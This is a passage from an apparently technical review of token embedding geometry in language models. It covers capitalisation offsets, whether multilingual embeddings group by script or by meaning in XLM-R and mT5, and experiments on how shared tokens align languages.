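⟨*v*, *w*⟩ = *v*ᵀ Cov⁻¹ *w*

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the output embeddings, which records how their coordinates vary together. This measure gives the same answer before and after a change like the one above. They chose it so that properties that can vary independently, such as gender and capitalisation, have directions at right angles.

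They also tested whether the direction affects predictions. For prompts such as "Long live the", which Llama 2 continues with "king", they added a vector derived from the capital direction to *h*. This raised the probability of "King" relative to "king" but hardly changed the balance between "queen" and "king". Adding the vector for gender instead shifted the balance between "queen" and "king" and had little effect on capitalisation.

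The capitalisation direction overlapped with every language direction except French to Spanish. Park and colleagues attribute the overlap to differences in capitalisation rules between languages. German capitalises all nouns, so going from "ami" to "Freund" ("friend") changes the case as well as the language, whereas going from "année" to "año" ("year") changes only the language. A direction estimated from translation pairs can therefore include a capitalisation component unrelated to vocabulary or meaning.

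*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argues that the right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. This weakens them as evidence that the measure captures meaning. The objection has less force against the comparison with random pairs, which tests whether differences line up rather than whether directions are perpendicular. That comparison is noisy too, since the French "est" is also a piece of English words like "estuary", and both uses share one vector.

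### Offsets in newer models

Reif and colleagues looked for similar directions in the input embeddings of Llama 3 8B and several other models. They averaged the difference between each base word and its capitalised form, then added this offset to the vector of a base word. To see which word the model would produce for the sum, they inserted it into a prompt that repeats a placeholder and let the model continue the text. They counted the result as correct if, for example, "walk" plus the capital offset produced "Walk".

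They also tried capitalised words that the vocabulary splits into several tokens. The table gives the share that Llama 3 read correctly in English and EuroLLM-9B read correctly in the other languages.

| | Capitalised form is one token | Capitalised form is split |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 72% |
| German | 95% | 74% |
| Russian | 97% | 88% |
| Spanish | 97% | 90% |

The second column is the stronger evidence, because its words did not contribute to the average and the model had never received them as single vectors. The model still usually wrote out the whole word with its capital. The samples range from about 6,000 single-token forms in English to 66 in Russian.

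The offset for capitalisation worked about as well as the offsets for common inflections. In English, the plural noun offset succeeded for 92% of single-token forms and the past tense offset for 71%. Offsets for derived words such as "walkable" succeeded much less often, at 31% overall, and many of them were based on only a few pairs.

Reif and colleagues then used the offsets to replace about 10,000 entries of Llama 3's vocabulary, at both input and output, and fine-tuned only the offsets. The average score on nine English benchmarks fell from 62.9 to 62.1, but the score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell by 8.3 points. They kept the original entry wherever the model had failed to read the combined vector, so the small average loss does not cover replacing those entries. *Vocab Diet*, the 2026 version of the paper, extends the method to models trained with it from scratch and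 reports freeing 10 to 40% of vocabulary entries.

The offsets worked less well in models with more English words in their vocabulary. Llama 2 and Mistral, which have 8,000 to 10,000 such words, had more consistent offsets than Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3, which have about 40,000. Weight tying weakened the offsets further. Reif and colleagues conclude that a large vocabulary leads a model to learn each form individually. But these models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of vocabulary size.

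These offsets are all for capitals or word endings. Reif and colleagues used only tokens with a leading space as whole words, so they compared "␣walk" with "␣Walk", but not with "walk". There is much less evidence of a common direction for the leading space, and it comes mainly from the vector that Schäfer and colleagues added.

### A shared offset is not a tight cluster

The offset from lowercase to capitalised forms can be consistent across words even when pairs such as "now" and "Now" are not close together, and the reverse is also possible. In the made-up vectors below, the first matrix has a perfectly consistent offset and the second has very close pairs.

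| | Consistent offset | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| now | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Now | (1, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 0.1) |
| river | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| River | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1, −0.1) |

In the first matrix, adding (0, 0, 3) to a word's vector capitalises it. But "Now" is closer to "River" (cosine 0.90) than to "now" (0.32), so the capitalised words cluster together. In the second matrix, each word has a cosine of 0.995 with its capitalised form, but the offsets between the forms point in opposite directions for the two words and average to zero.

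The same geometry limits how far a shared offset can explain the cosine of 0.4 that Schäfer and colleagues measured. Suppose the lower-case vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, and every capitalised form is its lower-case form plus the same offset, which is at right angles to all the lower-case vectors. If a word and its capitalised form have cosine *c*, then two unrelated capitalised words have cosine 1 − *c*². For *c* = 0.4 that is 0.84, so "Now" would be more than twice as similar to "River" as to "now". If unrelated capitalised tokens are actually much less similar than that, most of the difference between "now" and "Now" must be particular to that pair.

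An averaged offset can still work well under those conditions, because the individual differences point in many directions and largely cancel over thousands of pairs, leaving the part that the pairs share. But cosine similarity is affected by every difference between two vectors, including traces of their random starting values.

Transforming every vector by a matrix *A* can change the cosines between them, as in the example of "now" and "river", but a consistent offset *o* remains consistent because *A*(*b* + *o*) − *Ab* = *Ao* for every base word *b*. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that claims about linear directions differ in which representations they treat as the same. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists a common subspace for all pairs and a successful linear probe as separate claims.

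*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) reports a related separation in the contextual vectors of Llama 2 7B. One transformation of these vectors brought out meaning, so that "Athens" − "Greece" + "China" gave "Beijing". Another brought out written form, so that "coding" − "code" + "dance" gave "dancing". Two words can be close in one subspace and far apart in another, and a single cosine over all the coordinates would not show this.

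### Small English models and simple rules

The merging experiments used English books and models of about 100 million parameters. Schäfer and colleagues saw the same trends in models and datasets up to three times larger, still far below the scale of current systems. More training should bring rare forms closer together, but it also gives a model more chances to learn how they differ, so it is hard to predict how the cosine of 0.4 would change.

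Their rules match forms by the string alone. The plural rule drops a final "s" from any token of at least four letters, so it would merge "news" with "new", and the capitals rule would merge "May" with "may". Such mistakes lower the average similarity and make merging more harmful, although the plural matches were generally acceptable in a manual check. A rule that used meaning or context might produce a smaller set of pairs that are safe to merge.

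The results for capitals may not carry over to other languages. In German, "essen" means "to eat" and "Essen" means "food", so a capital letter mid-sentence can mark a different part of speech. Reif and colleagues computed their capital offset separately for each language, so it remains unclear whether German and English tokens in one matrix share the same offset.

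## Do multilingual embeddings group by script or by meaning?

Multilingual embeddings group by both script and meaning, and the balance differs between models. Wen-Yi and Mimno compared the input embeddings of XLM-R-XL and mT5-XL. A token's nearest neighbours nearly all share its script in XLM-R-XL, while in mT5-XL they come from several scripts and are often translations. In both models, a linear classifier can still recover a token's script from its vector.

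### One list of tokens in two models

*Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling* (Goyal, Du and colleagues, 2021) introduced Facebook's XLM-R-XL, which has 3.5 billion parameters. *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) introduced Google's mT5 models, including mT5-XL, which has 3.7 billion. Both learned from web text in about 100 languages. The text did not pair sentences with their translations, so the models could learn that Swedish "när" corresponds to English "when" only from how people use the two words.

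Different tokenisers mark a leading space with different symbols, so Wen-Yi and Mimno converted these to a single symbol before looking for strings that occur in several vocabularies. Across six models, the average overlap was 60.4%, much of it in Latin script. XLM-R and mT5 had the largest overlap outside Latin script, at 59.4%, which made them the best pair for a multilingual comparison.

Wen-Yi and Mimno labelled each token with the Unicode category of most of its characters. For each category, they trained a classifier on equal numbers of tokens from inside and outside it. Without this balance, a classifier for a script that made up 1% of the vocabulary could reach 99% accuracy by classifying every token as outside the script. They then sampled 1% of the tokens at random and counted the categories among each token's 50 nearest neighbours.

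| | XLM-R-XL | mT5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Average classifier accuracy | 99.24% | 93.32% |
| Average number of categories among 50 neighbours | 1.64 | 7.61 |

The classifiers made nearly nine times as many errors on mT5-XL, but they were still far above chance. The neighbourhoods differ much more visibly.

### Three lists of neighbours

Of the 18 neighbours listed for "när" in XLM-R-XL, 15 are Swedish. Most are common function words such as "då" ("then"), "här" ("here") and "också" ("also"), but the list also includes "människor" ("people"). The two closest neighbours, though, are translations, English "when" and Danish "när".

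The mT5-XL list has many more translations, including Spanish "cuando", Portuguese "quando", French "quand" and Hebrew "כש". It covers at least ten languages but only two scripts, so counting scripts misses most of its variety. The list also seems to reflect a second meaning, "near". It includes English "near", Icelandic "nær" ("closer") and Estonian "lähe", which Wen-Yi and Mimno gloss as "go" but which also begins "lähedal" ("near"). Perhaps the tokeniser splits some Swedish words related to "nära" ("near") after "när", so that the same embedding row is trained on both meanings.

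The token "miliki" is a verb root meaning "possess" in both Malay and Swahili, which each took the word from Arabic. Of its 18 neighbours in XLM-R-XL, nine are labelled Swahili and seven Malay. Only a few are close in meaning, such as Malay "mempunyai" ("have"). Others mean "look", "register" or "picture". Two of the Swahili labels are doubtful, because "bawa" and "kata" are common Malay words for "carry" and "word". All 18 neighbours are in Latin script, so counting scripts gives one category for a neighbourhood that mixes two unrelated languages.

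In mT5-XL, the neighbours of "miliki" include Chinese 拥有 ("own"), Khmer មាន ("have"), Turkish "sahip" ("owner") and Spanish "tiene" ("has"). They also include "ilki" and "irklich" (a piece of German "wirklich", "really"), neither of which has an obvious connection with possession.

The third example is アメリカ, the Japanese word for America, written in katakana. A poster by Wen-Yi and Mimno lists 20 neighbours for it in XLM-R-XL. Six mean America or the United States, including Korean 미국, Chinese 美国 and two Persian spellings. Most of the rest are other places, such as フランス ("France") and 東京 ("Tokyo"). This neighbourhood has four scripts, far more than the model's average. For mT5-XL, 15 of the 17 listed neighbours mean "America" or "American", counting the fragment "Meerika". The other two are the katakana words for England and France. The list covers nine scripts, including Georgian, Tamil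 and Thai.

XLM-R-XL therefore also places some translations close together, even across scripts. The difference between the two models is one of degree.

### Why script can be separable when neighbours are mixed

The earlier made-up vectors for "water" and "вода" were neighbours even though their scripts were perfectly separable. A more general model shows what each result depends on. This is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a script part of length *a* and a meaning part of length *b*. All Latin tokens have the same script part, all translations of a word have the same meaning part, and different parts are at right angles to one another. Then

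"water" = *a* × Latin + *b* × WATER

"вода" = *a* × Cyrillic + *b* × WATER

where "Latin", "Cyrillic" and "WATER" stand for directions of length 1. Each vector has length √(*a*² + *b*²). The inner product of "water" and "вода" is *b*², because only their meaning parts agree, so their cosine is *b*² / (*a*² + *b*²). For "water" and "seven", only the script parts agree, and the cosine is *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²).

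| Cosine between | *a* = 1, *b* = 2 | *a* = 2, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Translations in different scripts | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unrelated words in the same script | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Unrelated words in different scripts | 0 | 0 |

The ratio of *a* to *b* determines a word's nearest neighbours, which are its translations in the first case and words in its own script in the second. A classifier can separate the scripts perfectly in both cases by taking the inner product of each vector with the Latin direction. This product is *a* for every Latin token and 0 for every other token, so a threshold at *a*/2 separates them whatever the ratio of *a* to *b*.

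Let *r* be the cosine between the meaning parts of two related words, such as "America" and "France". If the words share a script, their full cosine is (*a*² + *rb*²) / (*a*² + *b*²). This is higher than the cosine between translations in different scripts when *r* is greater than 1 − *a*²/*b*², which is 0.75 for *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. A closely related word in the same script can therefore rank above a translation, which may be why mT5-XL's neighbours of アメリカ include the katakana words for England and France.

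The second case fits XLM-R-XL less well. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, every katakana word would be closer to アメリカ than any translation in another script is, but the Korean translation ranks fourth, ahead of the katakana word for France. The strength of the script part probably varies between tokens, and it may be weaker in Japanese because ordinary Japanese text mixes scripts.

Real vectors also vary from token to token, partly because they retain traces of their random starting values. Suppose this adds independent, normally distributed variation with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The classifier above then makes an error when the variation moves a token more than *a*/2 along the script direction toward the other script. An accuracy of 93.3% requires *a* to be about 3σ, and 99.2% requires about 4.9σ.

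That can be a very small part of a vector. XLM-R-XL's embeddings have 2,560 dimensions, so the total variation has a length of about √2560 × σ, or 51σ. With a script part of 4.9σ, two otherwise unrelated tokens in the same script would have an average cosine of less than 0.01. A classifier could therefore separate scripts almost perfectly even if script had little influence on which tokens are neighbours. Variation in a real matrix is less uniform, but the calculation shows why classifier accuracy is a poor measure of how strongly script organises the embeddings.

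### Could the mixed neighbourhoods be noise?

Diverse neighbours are evidence of shared meaning only if they differ from a random selection of tokens from the vocabulary. If a category makes up a share *p* of the vocabulary, the probability that it occurs at least once among 50 random tokens is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. For a share of 1%, this is already 39.5%.

In a made-up vocabulary with one category at 50%, two at 10%, four at 5% and ten at 1%, fifty random tokens would cover 10.6 categories on average, more than the 7.61 for mT5-XL. The true baseline depends on the real shares, and Wen-Yi and Mimno do not report one for the neighbour counts. A matrix whose neighbours include some translations and much noise could have the same average as one whose neighbours are nearly all meaningful. The lists of examples suggest that many are meaningful, but Wen-Yi and Mimno selected those tokens and do not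 say how often neighbours are translations overall. One could measure this by using a bilingual dictionary to count translations among the neighbours and among random tokens of the same script and frequency.

Comparing models of different sizes gives better evidence that the neighbourhoods are not pure noise. Wen-Yi and Mimno took about 45,000 tokens that the XLM-R, mT5 and BLOOM model families have in common. They found each token's 100 nearest neighbours among these tokens and counted how many neighbours two models shared. Two random sets of 100 would share about 0.2 tokens on average. The XLM-R models shared up to 60, with the highest overlap between the XL and XXL sizes, and mT5 models typically shared 20 to 30. The smallest BLOOM model shared only 5 to 10 with other models.

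The mT5 neighbourhoods are much more stable across model sizes than chance would predict, though most of their members change from one size to another. The overlap also does not show what the stable neighbours have in common. Wen-Yi and Mimno report the accuracies and category counts only for the XL models, so it is unclear whether the smaller mT5 models mix scripts to the same degree.

Another comparison measured whether one embedding matrix could be rotated to match another. It forms weighted sums of each matrix's columns, which hold one number per token, and finds the pair of sums, one from each matrix, with the highest cosine. That cosine was 0.99 for XLM-R models of different sizes and 0.95 to 0.97 for mT5 models, compared with no more than 0.27 for a random matrix. This measures agreement only in the best-matching direction, and Wen-Yi and Mimno describe it as an upper bound on how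 well the matrices can match. A component shared by every token, or a direction related to token frequency, could by itself bring the cosine close to 1. The neighbour overlaps are therefore better evidence of whether the detailed arrangement is the same.

Wen-Yi and Mimno also checked whether frequent tokens have more diverse neighbours. They estimated token frequencies from a sample of mT5's training text, divided the vocabulary into ten frequency bands, and found no correlation between frequency and the number of categories among a token's neighbours. If noise in rare tokens were the main source of diversity, their neighbours should have spanned more categories. Still, similar counts could have different causes, since rare tokens might have mixed neighbours because training barely moved them, and frequent tokens because they lie near their translations.

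### What counts as a category

The abstract describes the 7.61 categories as writing systems, but they also include numbers, punctuation and symbols. An English token with 48 Latin neighbours, one number and one emoji would have a count of three, although only one of those categories is a script. A neighbourhood of only Japanese tokens can also count as three, while one that mixes German, Turkish and Vietnamese tokens counts as one.

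Numbers and symbols reverse the general pattern on the two-dimensional maps. They cluster in mT5-XL but are scattered in XLM-R-XL, where scripts form isolated groups. Such maps can distort distances, however. A count restricted to letters would be easier to interpret.

The type of word also affects the result. In mT5-XL, katakana tokens have more diverse neighbours than hiragana tokens, and those neighbours are most often Latin. Japanese uses katakana for many loanwords, such as コンピュータ ("computer"), which have close equivalents in other languages. Hiragana is more common in native words and grammatical endings, many of which have no exact equivalent. So katakana tokens may have mixed neighbours because of what the words mean, not their script. Pairs such as アメリカ and 米国 could test this, since both mean the United States but only the first is a katakana loanword. If their neighbourhoods are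 equally mixed, meaning is the more likely cause.

### The same sound in two scripts

Tokens from different scripts can also have close embeddings because they represent the same sound. Sannigrahi and Bawden (2023), in *Investigating Lexical Sharing in Multilingual Machine Translation for Indian Languages*, trained translation models from Hindi, Nepali and Gujarati into English. Hindi and Nepali use the Devanagari script, while Gujarati has its own. The two scripts correspond closely. For example, Gujarati પ and Devanagari प both represent "pa". The table gives the cosines between the embeddings of five such units in a multilingual model that kept the original scripts.

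| Gujarati | Devanagari pa | ma | da | ka | fa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pa | **0.73** | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| ma | 0.18 | **0.75** | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| da | 0.02 | 0.25 | **0.35** | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| ka | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.02 | **0.66** | 0.01 |
| fa | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.20 | **0.45** |

Units with the same sound have an average cosine of 0.59, compared with 0.12 for the other pairs in the table. Their average cosine with all other tokens is at most 0.04. The match is weakest for "da", whose cosine of 0.35 is not much higher than the 0.26 between Gujarati "da" and Devanagari "ka".

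The model had no access to sound, so the way these units are used must have brought their embeddings together. Hindi and Gujarati share many words with the same pronunciation, often from Sanskrit. A unit such as "pa" therefore occurs in the same words in both languages, and those words have the same English translations. Sound, word meaning and the English target all predict that the units will be close, and the experiment can't separate them. The training also linked the languages more directly than that of XLM-R or mT5, because every sentence came with a translation.

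Sannigrahi and Bawden also converted the Gujarati text to Devanagari before training, so that the languages could share more tokens. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The best score rose only from 11.82 to 11.96 for Gujarati and from 12.52 to 12.56 for Nepali, and fell from 15.64 to 14.38 for Hindi. They also rewrote half of the words in the test sentences in the other script, and a model trained on the original scripts lost only 0.2 BLEU points on Gujarati and 0.7 on Hindi.

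They conclude that the model had already learned to match the two scripts. The scores are low enough that some failures to match might not show, but the result agrees with the cosines. It also makes mixed neighbourhoods harder to interpret, because a neighbour from another script may be a piece of similar-sounding words with no meaning of its own.

### Why do XLM-R and mT5 differ?

Wen-Yi and Mimno do not explain why the two models differ, because that would require new training runs. But the papers that introduced the models show which explanations are possible.

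| | XLM-R-XL | mT5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Encoder | Encoder and decoder |
| Input and output embeddings | Probably tied | Untied |
| Training task | Fill in hidden tokens | Write out hidden spans |
| Reported sampling exponent | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Size of training collection | 167 billion tokens | 6.4 trillion tokens |
| Tokens processed in training | 0.5 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Length of training sequences | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |

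*Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models* (Chung, Févry and colleagues, 2020) lists the Base and Large versions of XLM-R as tied, meaning that they use one matrix for both input and output embeddings. Goyal and colleagues do not mention tying for the XL version, but its reported size suggests it. An embedding matrix with 250,000 rows and 2,560 columns has 640 million weights. If the layers have the usual proportions, each has about 12 × 2,560² weights, or 2.83 billion for all 36. Adding one embedding matrix gives 3.47 billion, close to the reported 3.5 billion, while adding two gives 4.11 billion. The mT5 models follow the T5.1.1 recipe, which keeps the two matrices separate according to Hugging Face's *t5 v1 1 xxl* model page.

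Tying the input and output embeddings could plausibly strengthen script groups. To predict a Thai token, a model must give low scores to the tokens of nearly every other language. If all Thai output vectors share a component, the model can raise all their scores together by moving its final vector *h* in that direction. In a tied model, the input vectors then share that component too. Lopardo and colleagues did not test scripts, but they found that tied matrices resemble output matrices more than input matrices. A comparison of nearest neighbours in the tied Qwen3-4B and the untied Qwen3-8B also supported this.

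This explanation is easy to test without new training because mT5-XL's weights are public. If it is right, neighbourhoods in the model's output matrix should be less mixed than those in its input matrix.

In the closest controlled comparison, Chung and colleagues trained tied and untied versions of a multilingual model similar to BERT under otherwise equal conditions. The tied version averaged 62.3 on a set of multilingual tasks, and the untied version averaged 62.7. Either untying had little effect on the cross-language structure, or that structure mattered little for these tasks. The task scores are consistent with both explanations, but running Wen-Yi and Mimno's measurements on both models would isolate the effect of tying.

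XLM-R-XL and mT5 are trained on different tasks. XLM-R-XL predicts each hidden token at its own position, using the text on both sides. mT5's encoder reads text with short spans removed, and its decoder generates the missing spans one token at a time. The spans average three tokens and cover 15% of the text. It is not obvious why either task should favour meaning over script, and neither model's paper tests whether it does.

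Both models sample text from small languages more often than their share of the data would give. The probability of choosing a language is proportional to its amount of text raised to a power α. If one language has 100 times as much text as another, it is chosen about 25 times as often when α is 0.7, and about 4 times as often when α is 0.3.

Xue and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues both report an α of 0.3. If these values are right, sampling cannot explain the difference. However, *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022), which retrained the Base version of XLM-R, states that the original model used 0.7. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced the model, had reported 0.3. Goyal and colleagues say they used the same distribution as the 2019 paper, so the value for XLM-R-XL is uncertain.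 Even if the values did differ, the effect on neighbourhoods is unknown.

To build mT5's training text, Xue and colleagues assigned each web page to its main language and kept it if the language detector was at least 70% confident, compared with 99% for the earlier English-only collection. The lower threshold may have let in more pages that mix languages, where a word and its translation can occur close together. XLM-R's training text was filtered differently, by comparing pages with Wikipedia text, which may have removed more of these mixed pages. Nobody has trained otherwise identical models on mT5's and XLM-R's training text to compare their embeddings.

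The amount of training seems less likely to be decisive, at least within the XLM-R family. XLM-R Large processed 6 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as XLM-R-XL, yet the models in that family had the most similar neighbourhoods in Wen-Yi and Mimno's comparison. Cross-language structure may also come from tokens that two languages share, and experiments can test this by controlling how many they share. Those experiments do not explain why these two models differ, because the models' vocabularies overlap so much.

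### Newer models

A limited search found no study that repeats Wen-Yi and Mimno's comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the input embeddings of recent multilingual models look more like those of XLM-R-XL or mT5-XL.

*Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) measures similarity between whole languages and finds that script is not the deciding factor. In XLM-R, the similarities separate Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages into distinct groups. Script alone would not produce these groups, because Indo-Aryan languages use several scripts, while Germanic and Romance languages mostly share one. XLM-R's individual token vectors can therefore have a strong script component even though the model also represents relationships between languages that cut across scripts.

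*One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The same sentence can appear in either script, so the script changes while the language and meaning stay the same. Comparing English with Russian does not allow this, because the language changes too. The study compares features extracted from a model's internal activity, so its results do not directly describe the embedding matrix. The same design would work there with pairs such as "voda" and "вода", the two Serbian spellings of "water". But Russian also has "вода" and Czech has "voda", so each word's embedding may reflect other languages too. Longer words that only Serbian uses would make a cleaner test, provided the tokeniser keeps each spelling as a single token.

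## What brings the tokens of two languages together?

Multilingual models such as mT5 place some words near their translations, even though they learn from unpaired text. One explanation is that tokens found in both languages, such as "Berlin" in English and German, act as anchors for the other words. Alternatively, similar patterns of use may be enough. Words for "dog" occur near words for "bone" and "bark" in any language, and a model that processes every language with the same layers could use fewer of its weights by giving matching words similar vectors. This could work even for languages that share no tokens.

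Comparing real language pairs can't separate the effect of shared tokens from that of similar grammar, because the two often occur together. Spanish, for example, shares more tokens with English than Hindi does, and its grammar is also closer to that of English. Most of the evidence also comes from transfer, in which researchers fine-tune a model on a task in one language and test it in another. A model can succeed at this simply because word pieces from the fine-tuning data reappear in the test. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) tested how well models recognise names across 16 languages. An English-only BERT did worse as the languages shared fewer word pieces, and scored near zero across scripts, because it had no multilingual knowledge to transfer and could rely only on repeated pieces.

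### Fake English

To remove shared tokens without changing the language, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) created "fake English" in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* by adding a large constant to the Unicode number of every character in English Wikipedia. Fake English keeps the grammar, meanings and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any other language. The researchers trained BERT models on real or fake English together with a second language, then fine-tuned them on the real or fake English alone. They tested the models on XNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%.

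| Accuracy in | Trained with English | Trained with fake English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% |

Removing every shared word piece lowered scores by at most 1.4 points. Word order mattered more. When K and colleagues heavily shuffled the words within each training sentence, the fake-English model's score fell to 62.5% for Spanish and 43.1% for Hindi. Shuffling still preserves which words occur together in a sentence. When K and colleagues removed that information too, by replacing the second language's text with random words drawn at their usual frequencies, accuracy fell to between 34% and 37%, close to guessing.

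These scores describe the whole model, and much of the matching may happen in its later layers. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, looked at the token vectors themselves. They made fake English by adding 2,048 to each token's number after tokenisation, so token 195 became token 2243. They checked whether each token's nearest vector in the other language belonged to its copy, which a random guess would get right one time in 2,048.

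| Change to the model or text | Tokens matched to their copy |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Separate special tokens | 88% |
| No random replacements | 87% |
| Separate position vectors | 40% |
| All three of these changes | 18% |
| Much larger model | 63% |
| Much larger model, separate position vectors | 1% |
| Different text in each language | 28% |
| Fake English in reverse word order | 1% |

The unmodified model aligned most of its vocabulary even though the two languages had no words in common. They were still connected in other ways. BERT adds a learned vector to each token embedding to mark its position in the sentence, and the two languages shared these position vectors. They also shared special tokens, such as the one that hides a word. BERT's training also sometimes replaces a hidden word with a random token, which put fake-English tokens into English sentences and vice versa. Alignment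 dropped most when the languages no longer shared position vectors, although part of that drop may come from the measurement, which used the sum of the token and position vectors.

Reversing the word order keeps each word's neighbours the same but makes position misleading, because the first word of an English sentence now corresponds to the last word of its copy. Shuffling only makes position uninformative, which may be why it did less damage in K and colleagues' experiments.

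The effect of model size supports the idea that models align languages to save weights. A model with more parameters than it needs can store the two languages separately. However, these models were tiny, with under a million parameters in the standard version, and they learned from 17,000 sentences of the New Testament. Dufter and Schütze also trained a full-sized BERT on English, German and Hindi Wikipedia with a separate vocabulary for each language. It reached 57% on German XNLI and 45% on Hindi. Removing the three kinds of anchor reduced these scores to 37% and 38%.

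### Choosing which tokens to share

The fake-English studies compare sharing some tokens with sharing none, and don't test whether it matters which tokens are shared. To test this, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained 24 bilingual models, each pairing English with Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili under one of four token-sharing rules. The models were GPT-2-style transformers with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings.

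All the models used XLM-R's tokeniser, so text was split in the same way throughout. If the tokeniser has *N* entries and *O*′ is the set of tokens to share, the new number for token *x* is

*x*′ = *x* + *N* if the text is in the second language and *x* is not in *O*′

*x*′ = *x* otherwise

Suppose *N* is 250,000 and "die" is token 68. If "die" is in *O*′, English and German text both use row 68. If not, German text uses row 250,068.

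To choose *O*′, Kallini and colleagues collected 100 occurrences of each shared token in each language and ran them through XLM-R. They averaged each token's contextual vectors within each language and computed the cosine between the two averages. The half of the tokens with the highest cosines formed the high-similarity set, and the rest the low-similarity set. The four rules were to share every overlapping token, only the high-similarity set, only the low-similarity set, or no tokens.

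In the English-Spanish pair, the low-similarity set makes up 77% of the running English text, compared with 21% for the high-similarity set. It must therefore include many of the most common tokens, not only false friends, which are strings that two languages share but use with different meanings. Overlap is also defined broadly, since a token counts as shared if it occurs even once in each language's text. By that definition, English and Chinese share 57,102 tokens.

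### When sharing a row outweighs meaning

Kallini and colleagues then took the 500 tokens most similar in meaning and the 500 least similar for each language pair, and measured how similar each token's vectors were across the two languages in their own models. They report Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average vector similarities divided by the standard deviation of those similarities. A positive value means that tokens with matching meanings had more similar vectors.

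| Paired with English | All shared | High-similarity shared | Low-similarity shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.13 | 4.16 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| German | 2.46 | 5.05 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Turkish | 1.77 | 3.51 | −1.15 | 0.56 |
| Chinese | 1.36 | 2.64 | −1.35 | 0.47 |
| Arabic | 1.26 | 1.92 | −0.99 | 0.65 |
| Swahili | 1.71 | 2.57 | −1.64 | 0.66 |

The negative numbers matter most for interpreting clusters. In the four more distant pairs, when only low-similarity tokens shared rows, their vectors were more alike across languages than those of tokens with matching meanings. In Spanish and German, the vectors in both groups were equally alike across languages. Kallini and colleagues suggest that closely related languages provide more contextual evidence to counteract a misleading shared row.

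However, this result comes partly from the way similarity was measured. The vectors come from layer 6, halfway through the model. A shared token enters the model as the same vector in both languages, with a cosine of 1, and six layers of context can only move the two uses apart. A token with two rows starts with two different vectors. The middle columns compare shared tokens with unshared ones, so they mix the effect of meaning with the effect of starting from the same vector.

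The outer columns give a fairer comparison because both groups are treated alike in each. When all tokens were shared, context had separated the uses of low-similarity tokens more than those of the other group. When none were shared, tokens with matching meanings were still somewhat closer, so some alignment arose without anchors. But part of that gap could come from something else, such as a difference in frequency between the groups.

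### Transfer with and without shared tokens

Kallini and colleagues fine-tuned each model on English and tested it on XNLI in the second language.

| Accuracy in | All shared | High-similarity shared | Low-similarity shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
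| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Without shared tokens, most of the models did little better than guessing in the second language, although their English scores were normal. Sharing even the low-similarity tokens helped in every language pair. The Turkish model, however, did worse with all tokens shared than with either half shared alone.

Arabic is the best evidence that the meaning of shared tokens matters as well as their quantity. The high- and low-similarity sets each contained 9,963 tokens and covered similar shares of the Arabic training text (9.9% and 8.2%), but sharing the high-similarity set gave accuracy 11.7 points higher than sharing the low-similarity set. Kallini and colleagues note that the high-similarity tokens in Arabic and Chinese are often English words that writers mix into their text.

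Some of the benefit may come from direct reuse, as with the English-only BERT. Fine-tuning on English can adjust the row of any token that English uses, and the Spanish test then uses the adjusted rows of the tokens the two languages share. Transfer scores therefore don't measure how much the shared tokens drew together other words, such as "dog" and "perro".

### Do newer models need anchors more?

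Removing overlap lowered the score by 1.4 points in Spanish for K and colleagues and by 32 points for Kallini and colleagues. One possible reason is that in BERT, which K and colleagues used, the two languages still share other things when their words are separate, especially position vectors. The models of Kallini and colleagues encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention mechanism, so they don't add a shared position vector to the token embeddings. But the two studies also used different training tasks and texts, and no experiment has isolated the reason.

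Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, repeated the fake-English test on current designs with 360 million and 7 billion parameters. They measured whether a fact learned in one language is available in the other. Their 2,048 facts were invented, such as what a fictional company sells, and appeared in training a controlled number of times in each language. They then fitted

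accuracy in A = α + β_A × exposures in A + β_B × exposures in B

and scored sharing as 100 × β_B / β_A. A score of 100% means that reading a fact in language B helps as much as reading it in A.

| Two copies of English | Score |
|---|---|
| Separate tokens, 360M | −2.6% |
| Separate tokens, 7B | −1.5% |
| A fifth of each embedding shared, 360M | 8.6% |
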